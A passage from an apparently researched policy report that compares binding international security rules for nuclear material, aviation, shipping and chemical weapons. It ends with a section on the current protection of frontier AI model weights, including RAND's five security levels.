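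A few arrangements go further. In 2010 the United States and India agreed on visits to certain Indian reprocessing plants. Everton and colleagues write that the visitors may look at the perimeter and entry points, go to the central alarm station, and complete a confidential joint report. India, a nuclear-armed country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted this limited foreign check on the security of specific plants in return for permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel.

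The fourth revision of INFCIRC/225 let governments move very radioactive material down a category, on the theory that the radiation would protect it from thieves. A reactor's used fuel, for example, might have dropped from Category I to Category II. The fifth revision, which the IAEA published in 2011, kept the rule but added that a government should "carefully consider" whether to lower the category if its threat assessment includes attackers who are willing to die. It also mentioned force-on-force exercises, in which a mock team attacks the site, as a way to test the protection of Category I material.

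Whether any of this binds the reactor's government depends on how the agreement refers to INFCIRC/225. Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* describes two kinds of agreement. Some require the parties to follow "all future revisions", so the 2011 text would bind both governments without a new signature. Many others name a particular revision. If this agreement named the fourth, the old rule on used fuel would remain the legal standard until the two governments amended the agreement.

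Even if the new text did apply, the government might not have to change anything. It decides for itself whether its threat assessment includes suicidal attackers, and if it includes them, the text only calls for careful thought. The supplier could raise the matter in consultations, but it would have trouble proving a breach.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

A buyer that dislikes one exporter's conditions could look for another exporter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are governments that export nuclear goods, limits this by agreeing on common export guidelines. The guidelines are not a treaty, but its members use INFCIRC/225 as the requirement for "effective physical protection" when they export certain nuclear material, equipment and technology, according to the IAEA's plan for the document's next revision. A buyer will therefore face much the same condition whichever member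 it approaches, and the condition becomes binding if the buyer accepts it in an agreement.

Supply agreements can incorporate the group's own documents in the same way. The agreement between Britain and Australia (UK government, 2018) defines "equipment" by the group's export list "as revised from time to time". A new version of the list applies automatically unless either government gives notice. This is a compromise between following every future revision and naming a single one, and agreements could do the same with INFCIRC/225.

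The group could also ask its members to check how well their customers protect what they buy. Holgate (2025) writes in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that disagreements between the United States and Russia have blocked progress on this.

### National regulations

For the people who run a nuclear site, national law matters more than any of these agreements. Hiroshima for Global Peace's survey *Accession status to nuclear security-related conventions* reports that the United Arab Emirates issued a regulation based on the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 in 2010, shortly before the IAEA published the final text, and that Nigeria drafted one in 2015. It also reports that by 2016 Japan had introduced a guideline on checking whether staff were trustworthy, though this did not impose a legal obligation.

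Countries with long-established nuclear industries tend to copy less of INFCIRC/225. Lackner writes that many regulators say they "follow the spirit" of the document but not necessarily every word, especially where they set a result for operators to achieve and leave the method open. This may work just as well, but it makes compliance harder for foreign experts to judge, because they cannot simply compare the national regulations with INFCIRC/225.

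### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member at once, and did so in April 2004 with resolution 1540. *Creating a 21st-Century Nuclear Material Security Architecture* (Luongo, 2010) says that the discovery of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had exposed gaps in earlier rules. The resolution requires governments to secure material that could be used in weapons of mass destruction, control its export, and report on what they have done. It applies even to countries that have signed no nuclear security treaty and buy nothing from Australia or the United States.

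The resolution does not turn INFCIRC/225 into law. *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012), from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, describes the recommendations as "implementing guidance" for the resolution. Following INFCIRC/225 is therefore a good way for a government to show how it is meeting its duty, but a government that does something else has not necessarily broken the resolution.

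Luongo found the reports that governments submitted under Resolution 1540 "very uneven". In 2022 the Security Council extended the resolution and its group of experts until 2032, but Holgate describes its implementation as slow. Disagreements among the Council's permanent members have also hampered the experts. The resolution covers more countries than any other route, but it may be the least precise about what they must do at a particular site.

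### INFCIRC/869 and peer review

At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, a group of governments pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's security guidance. The IAEA circulated the pledge to its members as INFCIRC/869. The pledge is only a political commitment, and promising to meet the guidance's "intent" allows governments to depart from its details.

The pledge did include one practical step, to make more use of foreign peer reviews. The main one is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which the IAEA has offered since 1995. According to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016), the IAEA assembles a team of five to nine experts, who normally spend two weeks in the country, and the whole process, from planning to the final report, can take a year and a half.

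The team usually starts with national laws, the regulator and how the government assesses threats. If the government agrees, the team also visits a facility. At the research reactor, it would look at things like the security plan, staff vetting, alarms and how long guards and police need to respond. It can also review transport, other radioactive material and computer security.

The IAEA's guidelines for these missions state that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". There are several practical differences between a mission and an inspection:

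- The government decides whether to invite a team and which subjects it will review.
- The team's recommendations do not bind the government.
- The IAEA treats the whole report as "highly sensitive", and the host government decides whether to release any of it.

These conditions make missions acceptable to governments that would refuse an inspector. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all hosted one by 2016, and China had asked for one. But other countries learn very little from a mission, because the IAEA usually announces only that it took place, when, and who led it. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the system does not give outsiders substantive information about whether a country's security is effective.

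The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have published the results on their national systems, which shows that governments can release part of a report. Nilsson and colleagues point out that most information about laws and procedures is not confidential, while details of a particular facility often are.

According to NTI, the IAEA had carried out 74 missions in 46 countries by October 2016 and more than 100 missions by early 2026. That is a small number for three decades. Nilsson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 20 missions a year to review every country with a nuclear programme every five years and every country with strong radioactive sources every ten. Holgate reports that there were three missions in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic.

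### Do countries follow the guidance?

Because peer review reports are secret, much of the public evidence on compliance comes from the United States. American teams have visited foreign sites since 1974 to see whether the protection of US-supplied material meets INFCIRC/225. GAO reviewed the records of 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, with these results:

| Result | Visits |
|---|---|
| Site met the IAEA's recommendations | 27 |
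| Site did not meet them | 21 |
| Unknown, because the team could not assess the site or records were missing | 7 |

Of the 48 visits with a known result, 44 per cent found a site below the recommended level. This is a poor record for sites that mostly held dangerous material under a binding promise of adequate protection. However, the figure can't be used as a failure rate for nuclear sites worldwide. The teams concentrated on research reactors with highly enriched uranium and gave some priority to sites with known problems, which would make the results look worse. But they could visit only where governments let them in, and the sites they never saw may have been weaker. The figure also counts visits rather than sites, so a site that failed twice appears twice.

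The teams had no right of access under any of the 27 agreements. Twelve facilities that had received Category I quantities of American uranium had never had a visit. American officials aimed to visit each country with such quantities at least every five years, but GAO found that they had met this goal for only two countries and missed it for 21. In 13 of the 21 cases where a site failed, the next visit came five years or more later.

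Sites responded differently to a bad result. At one site, a team recommended fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later saw an armed guard at the building, a new 12-foot fence under construction and motion detectors around the complex. At a research reactor in another country, the site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA's recommendations were open to interpretation. Both objections had some basis in INFCIRC/225, even though a supply agreement can make it binding.

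US funding may have had as much effect as the agreements. In ten countries, a US programme improved security at reactors that had fallen short, and by 2011 it had returned more than 1,240 kg of American highly enriched uranium to the United States. One country refused help with its security for nine years, and the problem ended only when the last of its highly enriched uranium left the country.

Thefts of nuclear material are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that a site could stop a determined attacker. The Department of Energy nevertheless argued that the best measure of success was that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when thieves took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. In 1990, well over a decade after that theft, American officials judged the site that had lost the rods to be well below the IAEA's recommendations.

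GAO recommended that the State Department seek access rights in new agreements, but warned it to consider what reciprocal rights would mean for American security. The State Department did not seek them, and in August 2015 its officials told GAO that they did not believe partner countries would accept such a clause. This was a prediction rather than the result of a negotiation, though American officials had considerable experience of these talks. Congress did not require such a clause either.

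The number of visits did increase, and by 2014, according to the Department of Energy, teams had visited almost all the sites that held Category I quantities and would admit them. But ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015) reported GAO's finding that year that American teams had not visited 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years. Together, those sites held over 3,500 kg of US-origin highly enriched uranium. The department blamed technical concerns and political problems, including access.

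The American record shows that a supplier can make INFCIRC/225 binding and still be unable to find out whether its partner complies. The promises may still have made a difference, but nobody made similar visits to sites not covered by such promises for comparison.

### What the Summits changed

President Obama invited leaders to the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and 47 countries took part. Three more Summits followed, the last in 2016. The Summits involved heads of government in a subject they had mostly left to officials, but produced no treaty. Luongo notes that all the 2010 commitments were voluntary, and that the Obama administration was reluctant to press for anything beyond the existing agreements.

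Instead, governments brought pledges, called "house gifts" when one country made them and "gift baskets" when several made them jointly. Some joint pledges went further than the IAEA's recommendations. In one, more than 20 countries promised not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and to convert or close existing reactors that used it as soon as feasible. INFCIRC/225 explains how to guard such uranium but has no explicit guidance on getting rid of it. For the research reactor, conversion would be a more lasting solution than a better fence, because the new fuel would be far less useful to a bomb-maker. NTI reports that two of those countries, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated their stocks.

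More than 30 countries made a similar commitment to set up programmes against insider threats. The Summits also put pressure on governments to ratify the 2005 Amendment. Only 41 states had ratified it by August 2010, and it took effect the month after the last Summit. Leaders had to report on their progress every two years, which gave them another reason to ratify, though many governments might have done so anyway.

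Some of this momentum has since disappeared. The IAEA published 11 of the joint commitments as information circulars, and Holgate describes most of them as dormant. In the five years to mid-2025, only the commitment on insiders attracted any new countries. A follow-up group of governments is "moribund", and one country that hosted a Summit has said its focus on nuclear security is over. As of 2023, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their nuclear security in the previous two years.

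Holgate, a long-standing advocate of stronger nuclear security, does not see all of this as failure. Governments had permanently removed many of the easiest risks, so they had fewer dramatic achievements to announce. All new research reactors now use low-enriched uranium, although no treaty requires it. But voluntary commitments evidently depended a good deal on leaders' attention, and they weakened once the meetings stopped.

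### The framework convention

Some experts wanted the Summits to produce something more permanent. In November 2010 Luongo, a former US Department of Energy official, proposed a framework agreement on the security of fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium and plutonium. It would have gathered the existing treaties, resolutions and voluntary programmes into one document, listed the actions needed, and required its members to carry them out. He suggested the UN climate convention as one model. A group of willing countries could start the agreement, and others could join later.

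Luongo also wanted a baseline standard for security, more openness between governments and a scientific council to review national plans. One idea was to link the alarms at civilian sites by satellite to an international monitoring centre, which Luongo expected to meet "stiff resistance" from nuclear bureaucracies. That expectation was surely right, because in 2001 governments had firmly rejected even a duty to report on physical protection.

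The proposal faced political obstacles too. Luongo thought it would be hard to sell to governments that saw nuclear terrorism as a low priority and were already struggling to meet their commitments. Some also resented new duties in a system that lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons.

Governments never adopted a framework convention. Fifteen years later, according to Holgate's survey of the field, the main treaties are still the amended Physical Protection Convention and the convention on nuclear terrorism, and neither has an enforcement mechanism. Summit statements supporting peer review and other confidence-building measures still have some influence, but Holgate finds little support for writing such measures into treaties.

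### The 2024 conference

After the Summits ended, an IAEA conference for ministers, held every four years, became the main high-level meeting on nuclear security. The latest, in Vienna in May 2024, ended without an agreed conclusion. According to Holgate, countries that had long challenged the Agency's role in nuclear security blocked consensus. Holgate does not name the countries, but says they have also become more aggressive in trying to weaken IAEA members' resolutions on nuclear security.

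The two co-presidents instead issued their own statement, which dozens of countries endorsed. Among other things, it continued the call to minimise highly enriched uranium. Groups of countries also agreed on two new joint statements, which the IAEA published as information circulars. The conference therefore ended much as the Summits had, with commitments from willing countries. Unlike the Summits, however, the 2024 conference was open to all IAEA members, so opponents who had no seat at the Summits could block a common text.

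The same year, however, South Africa joined the binding 2005 Amendment. The country is one of the few remaining holders of civilian highly enriched uranium and has often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security.

### The current revision

After a review that began in 2019, the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee approved plans at the end of 2024 to revise INFCIRC/225 together with the Fundamentals and the two other sets of Recommendations. The meetings on INFCIRC/225 alone involved more than 100 participants from over 60 countries.

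They concluded that INFCIRC/225 needed only a "limited revision". The IAEA's plan, dated December 2024, allows much the same modest changes as for the Fundamentals. Under the plan, drafters should generally keep the structure and level of detail. Before changing anything, they should consider whether the new material could go in a lower-level document instead.

Some gaps in the current text are quite large. Lackner points out that it does not use the term "computer security" and mentions cyber attacks in only two places. NTI wants the new version to recommend that countries set up formal, regularly reviewed programmes against insider threats. It argues that insiders took part in nearly every case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 2014, for example, an insider sabotaged a reactor at Doel in Belgium, and investigators never identified them. The Belgian authorities responded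 by extending surveillance and the ban on staff working alone in sensitive areas.

In late 2026 the text is still being drafted, which is step 5 of 14 according to an IAEA status entry. The schedule allows until February 2027 for this step. Experts began meeting in early 2025 and held a third meeting on the top-level documents that August, according to the nuclear transport industry body WNTI (2025). Member states are due to comment between July and October 2027, and the IAEA hopes to publish in the second quarter of 2029. That would be 18 years after the fifth revision, compared with a longest previous gap of about 12 years.

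### Does legal use make the text harder to tighten?

The success of INFCIRC/225 may be one reason for this caution. When a supply agreement requires the parties to follow every future revision, a stricter revision creates new treaty duties for both of them. A government that expects this has good reason to resist the change while the text is still a draft. Where agreements and regulations name an older revision, the problem is delay. Lackner argues that governments will take longer to adopt more ambitious changes, perhaps until the next revision is already under way, and therefore recommends a small number of important changes. The IAEA's plan also cites "the importance of the stability of the Recommendations for States" as a reason to limit the revision.

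The history of the fifth revision makes the argument less convincing. By 2010 many supply agreements already relied on INFCIRC/225, and governments still agreed to add force-on-force exercises and the warning about suicidal attackers. Legal use even helped preserve the document's detail. The IAEA wanted the document to fit into its new Nuclear Security Series, where Recommendations are fairly general. Everton and colleagues explain that fitting it in completely would have removed much of the detail on how to protect each category of material. The drafters kept that detail, partly because suppliers needed a text precise enough to judge whether a partner was complying.

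Legal use probably makes INFCIRC/225 harder to change in either direction, but it is only one of several possible reasons for the slow pace. All member states have to agree on the text, and the countries that blocked consensus in 2024 will be able to comment on it. Holgate regards the outcome as an important test of whether nuclear security at the IAEA is getting stronger or weaker.

Suppliers may not need to wait for the result. Everton and colleagues suggested in 2010 that future agreements could use a more general INFCIRC/225 for ordinary power-station fuel and add detailed requirements for Category I material, either in an annex or by reference to the IAEA's lower-level guides. The supplier and the buyer could then agree on stricter protection for the research reactor without other countries' consent. They would still have to amend their treaty, and Everton and colleagues warn that this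 is not trivial even when the changes are small.

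## Where have states accepted binding security rules?

Governments have accepted binding security rules, with some form of outside check, for airports, ports and chemical plants. This suggests that security is not by nature too sensitive for international rules. In 2005, however, the French delegation argued that duties governments could accept in nuclear safety were unacceptable in nuclear security. Governments also turned down a binding requirement in nuclear safety in 2015, although much less is secret in that field.

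### Airports and airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has 193 member states. Its governing Council adopted the first international rules on aviation security in March 1974, as Annex 17 to ICAO's founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention. The rules applied from February 1975, seven months before the IAEA issued INFCIRC/225. Respect for sovereignty did not prevent their adoption. Article 1 of the convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and Article 3 excludes military, customs and police aircraft.

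The ICAO Council's power to set standards comes from Article 37, which concerns the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. *Annex 17* (2022) still defines a standard as something "necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation". ICAO thus treated protection against attack as part of safety. The IAEA's advisory groups suggested a similarly broad reading of "standards of safety" in 2023, but member states have not used that reading to issue security standards.

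States "will conform" to the standards in Annex 17 and "will endeavour to conform" to its recommended practices. Among other things, the standards require each government to:

- write a national security programme and name the authority responsible for it
- screen passengers and their cabin baggage before they board
- keep a bag off the aircraft if its owner has not boarded, unless staff have identified it as unaccompanied and screened it
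- check the backgrounds of people who can enter restricted areas without an escort, and repeat the checks
- have inspectors who are independent of the people they inspect

These rules are public, while the detailed procedures are in a manual with restricted circulation. Governments still decide much through national risk assessments, such as which parts of an airport need the tightest control. But a government that sees no threat must still screen passengers, whereas Principle G of the nuclear treaty sets no such minimum.

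ICAO standards are binding only in a qualified sense, because Article 38 of the Chicago Convention allows a state that finds a standard impracticable to depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. This duty to comply or report a difference is still more than governments accepted for nuclear material, since the experts of 2001 ruled out any duty to report on physical protection.

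ICAO began checking compliance long after it adopted the rules. At first it evaluated airports only where governments agreed, and it found "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide", according to ICAO's *Background and Evolution*. Governments moved quickly to introduce mandatory audits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to ICAO's *The Creation of the USAP*, the Assembly of all members raised the idea of an audit programme that October, ministers endorsed mandatory audits in February 2002, and the first audit took place that November.

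Every member state is subject to these audits under a memorandum it signs with ICAO. The full report goes only to the audited state and to ICAO staff who need it, according to ICAO's *USAP Principles*. Other governments see charts of how far the state complies with Annex 17 and how well its oversight system works.

ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* sets out a separate procedure for failures that create an immediate risk, such as unscreened baggage going onto aircraft. Once an ICAO committee confirms the finding, the state receives it in writing within 15 days of the auditors' final briefing, and then has at most 15 days to act. If it does not fix the problem in time, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved "significant security concern". The notice gives no details, so an attacker who saw it would not learn which weakness to exploit.

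ICAO handles safety differently and publishes its safety audit results. A progress report by ICAO (2025) names the six states with unresolved safety concerns at the end of 2024. For security, it gives only the number of states, 11.

ICAO cannot fine a state that fails to meet its security standards or close that state's airports. Other governments can refuse to let the state's airlines land. They can also ask for extra security measures on particular flights, and Annex 17 requires the state to meet such requests as far as practicable.

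The results are mixed. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 188 states, and average compliance with Annex 17 was about 71 per cent. The weakest part of national oversight was quality control, meaning governments' own checks on whether their measures work. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the audits planned for 2022 to 2024. Even so, ICAO carried out 31 audits in 2024, eight of them from documents alone, while the IAEA carried out three peer review missions on nuclear security. ICAO audited China and the United States in 2023, and India, Japan and Pakistan in 2024.

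### Ships and ports

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had no comparable security code in 2001. That November its Assembly agreed unanimously to develop new measures, and in December 2002 a conference in London adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code. The conference made the Code binding through a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The chapter and the Code took effect in July 2004. A European Union regulation (2004) reprints both texts and applies them in EU law.

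The rules cover passenger ships, larger cargo ships and offshore drilling units on international voyages, along with the port facilities that serve them. Warships are exempt. Part A of the Code is mandatory, and Part B is guidance.

If the research reactor's fuel arrives on an ordinary cargo ship, the ship must have a security officer, a silent alarm and a security plan approved by the country whose flag it flies. The port facility must have its own security assessment and plan, approved by the government of the country it is in. The port requirements protect a fixed site on national territory, which governments had refused to cover in the nuclear treaty of 1980, but they do not extend to the reactor's fuel store.

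Each government sets a security level from 1 to 3 for its own ships and ports. If a port's level is higher than the one the ship's flag state has set, the ship must meet the port's level. The port's government can therefore raise the standard for a foreign ship, but under the Physical Protection Convention no government can do this for a nuclear plant in another country.

The flag state, or an organisation it authorises, certifies the ship. Officers in a foreign port may ask to see the certificate and must accept it if it is valid, unless they have clear grounds for believing that the ship does not comply. In that case they can inspect, delay or detain the ship. They can also expel it, or refuse a ship entry, but only if the ship poses an immediate threat that they cannot remove in another way. A ship that they delay unduly is entitled to compensation. Port officers already carried out similar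 checks for safety, and IMO guidance describes expulsion as an addition to that system.

The Code also keeps the ship's security plan confidential, and foreign officers normally have no right to read it. If reading part of it is the only way to confirm or correct a failure, they may see the relevant section with the consent of the master or the flag state. They may not see some parts, including the location of the alarm buttons and the procedures for responding to an attack, unless the governments concerned agree.

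Ports face a weaker international check than ships. A government reports to the IMO which of its port facilities have approved security plans, and other governments can see the list, but the Code gives foreign officers no right to inspect the port. Pressure on a badly run port comes indirectly, through shipowners. A ship must keep security records for its last ten port calls, and the next country it visits may ask about them, so shipowners have a reason to avoid ports that could cause them trouble later.

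The European Union went further with a regulation that requires member states to submit to inspections by the European Commission, including visits to a sample of ports. The inspection reports are secret, and a government has three months to explain how it is correcting any shortcomings. By 2004, the regulation applied to all five states that had called revision of the nuclear convention "inopportune" in 1999. The arrangement would be hard to copy worldwide because the EU has courts and powers that the IAEA lacks, but it shows that these governments could accept foreign inspectors examining how they protected sensitive sites at home.

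### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check compliance. They look for banned weapons and do not assess how well sites are guarded, so their work is closer to IAEA safeguards than to a review of nuclear security. The convention is relevant here because it gives foreign inspectors access to places that governments want to keep secret.

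Much of this work is routine. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, the United Kingdom declares its relevant chemical sites every year, and OPCW inspectors can visit most of them. Challenge inspections are more demanding. In these, one party asks the OPCW to inspect a place in another party's territory, whether or not that party has declared it.

Suppose a government suspects that a foreign military laboratory is making nerve agent. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable:

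1. The OPCW tells the host country which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. Nobody on the team may come from the host or from the country that made the request.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. The host may propose a different perimeter from the one requested, but must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival.
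4. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter after another 72 hours, the host's version applies. It must enclose the whole of the area originally requested.
5. The host must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival.

Inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, under rules called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. For a group of sensitive buildings, it may ask the inspectors to choose a few at random to inspect, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room.

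But if the host withholds full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect national security to hide a violation.

After the inspection, Article IX of the convention requires the OPCW to send all parties the final report, which includes the team's assessment of how far the host cooperated. Under Article XII, the parties can suspend an offender's rights under the convention, recommend joint measures against it and, in grave cases, take the matter to the United Nations. As written, this is the most intrusive of the three systems and its results reach the most governments, but it is also the least tested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

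Managed access would also need changes to work for nuclear security. A host can cover a computer in a laboratory because the inspectors are looking for nerve agent. At the research reactor, the reviewers would be there partly to examine the alarm console, so covering it would defeat the purpose. Other techniques would transfer more easily. For example, a single reviewer could pick one door out of ten and watch how the guards respond when somebody opens it, without seeing the plans for the other nine. ICAO's audits are the better precedent overall, since its auditors examine the defences themselves.

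### Nuclear safety as a contrary case

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is a binding treaty covering civil nuclear power plants on land, but its duties are general. Each party reports on how it is meeting them, and the parties question one another at review meetings held roughly every three years. A country with a poor record faces criticism from its peers but no penalty.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a firmer rule. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), it submitted a new paragraph for Article 18, on design and construction, in December 2013. Plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and to limit the effects of any that happened. The most contentious part was that these objectives "shall also be applied at existing plants" to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements", as quoted in PreventionWeb's *US, Europeans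 row over post Fukushima nuclear safety step*.

The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada signalled their opposition, as Dahl reported for Reuters in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. The proposal would have pressed countries to bring old reactors closer to the standard of new ones, which could be expensive. Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015). That concern was reasonable, because the 2005 Amendment on physical protection had by then been waiting almost ten years for enough ratifications, and the United States was among the countries that had not yet ratified it.

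At a one-day conference in February 2015, the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It contains principles based on the Swiss text but creates no legal obligation, and it adds the "reasonably practicable" qualification for older plants. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in a statement on ENSI's website, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

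Secrecy cannot explain this outcome, because designing a reactor to contain an accident reveals little to an attacker. Governments also did not deny that accidents elsewhere could affect them. Singapore's representative told the conference that nuclear safety concerned all states, including those without nuclear plants (Foo, 2015, *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*). But Singapore had no way to make a foreign plant owner pay for improvements.

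### What separates the cases

Several conditions could explain the different outcomes. In the table, "ratification" means that each state must formally approve a new rule before the rule binds it.

| Case | Can foreign states withhold something valuable? | Was there a recent shock? | Can outsiders check without exposing defences? | Do new rules need ratification? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
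| Aviation security, 2001–2002 | Yes, landing rights | Yes, 11 September | Yes, through confidential audits | No | Stricter standards and mandatory audits |
| Ships and ports, 2002 | Yes, entry to port | Yes, 11 September | Yes, through certificates | No | Binding rules that foreign ports enforce on ships |
| Chemical weapons, 1990s | Only in part, through trade in some chemicals | No single event | Yes, through managed access | Yes | Binding ban with inspections |
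| Nuclear safety, 2015 | No | Four years earlier, Fukushima | Yes, few defences are involved | Yes | Non-binding declaration |
| Nuclear security, 2005 | Only suppliers of material | Yes, 11 September | Probably, through confidential reviews | Yes | Binding duty with no set level and no outside check |

The power to withhold access best explains where states have accepted binding security rules. An airline or shipping company has to satisfy foreign governments to do business, so its own government gains from rules that those governments trust. A nuclear plant, however, can supply its national grid for decades without foreign permission. INFCIRC/225, the exception within the nuclear field, became binding mainly where a supplier could refuse to export.

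The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this explanation less well. Its ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members gives countries a reason to join, but it doesn't seriously threaten a member that cheats. A more likely explanation is that each government was giving up a weapon and wanted proof that its rivals had done the same. Governments have less reason to demand such proof about nuclear security, because they don't usually suspect one another of deliberately leaving plutonium poorly guarded.

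Attacks and accidents mainly affect when states accept binding rules. The 2001 attacks led to aviation audits and the ISPS Code within about fifteen months, but the nuclear amendment that followed in 2005 was weak, and the Fukushima accident did not produce a binding design rule. Aviation had security standards long before 2001, though the audits probably would not have come so soon without the attacks.

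All three successful systems could check compliance while protecting secrets, so a way to do both may well be necessary. It is clearly not enough, because the IAEA was already running confidential peer reviews when the experts excluded them from the nuclear amendment in 2001. The need for secrecy therefore explains the design of these checks, such as ICAO's secret reports and the closed sections of a ship's plan, better than it explains whether governments accept them.

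The nuclear amendment needed ratification, whereas many aviation and maritime security rules take effect unless enough states object. ICAO's Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of members object. The Council adopted a major revision of Annex 17 on 7 December 2001, with new provisions on domestic flights and cockpit protection, and the revision applied from 1 July 2002. Amendments to most of SOLAS also take effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. According to the preamble of the ISPS Code, governments extended SOLAS to port facilities because the convention offered "the speediest means" of bringing the measures into force.

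This is partly a matter of choice, since the experts of 2001 also opposed any easier procedure for raising the nuclear convention's standards later. But when hijacking became a serious problem, ICAO's Council could already use the power that governments had given it in 1944, mainly to make international flying safe and orderly. Nuclear negotiators had no such power to draw on and could not create it quickly.

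## What rules on protecting frontier AI weights exist now?

No treaty requires governments to make sure that AI companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The European Union and a few US states have laws on the subject, but these largely let each company decide which attackers it should be able to stop. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation.

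### Why anyone would steal weights

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes huge amounts of computing, data and research. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since overtaken both. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs, but still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and to pay for computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

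Theft of weights is harder to detect than theft of plutonium. An inventory should show that 2 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the company has to detect the act of copying. According to RAND, most advanced attackers persist for years before anyone discovers them. Weights are also harder to recover. When the authorities in Prague seized stolen uranium, the gang no longer had it, but a company that found its weights on somebody else's server could not know how many other copies existed.

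Some features of weights help the defender. Weights are large, often terabytes, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves storage. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 23 days if the hardware allowed only 8 megabits per second. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear, whereas plutonium separated in the 1970s could still be used in a bomb.

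As of December 2025 there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak by someone with permission to hold the weights may not count as theft, but the developer still loses control of them. The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

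In distillation, a developer puts many questions to somebody else's model and trains a new model on the answers, without obtaining the original weights. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attack methods because the new model can imitate the old one. A rule about locked server rooms would not stop it. A company defends against it by watching for suspicious queries and limiting how many each customer can make. Research ideas can also leak without the weights. In a later report, RAND calls them far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

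### RAND's five levels

Companies had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models, but had no common way to describe how much security that meant. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and proposed five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | One of the measures | Independent layers of security |
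|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on local devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and company insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder | 2 |
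| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

In nuclear terms, this is a shared set of design basis threats, which the 2005 Amendment does not provide. RAND's researchers wrote that flexible frameworks let organisations reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. Those differences matter when a failure would harm people outside the organisation. If a company says it has reached SL3, an outsider at least knows which attackers it claims it can stop.

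The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also argued about whether companies could limit how fast data leaves a store without harming legitimate work. In 2024, RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

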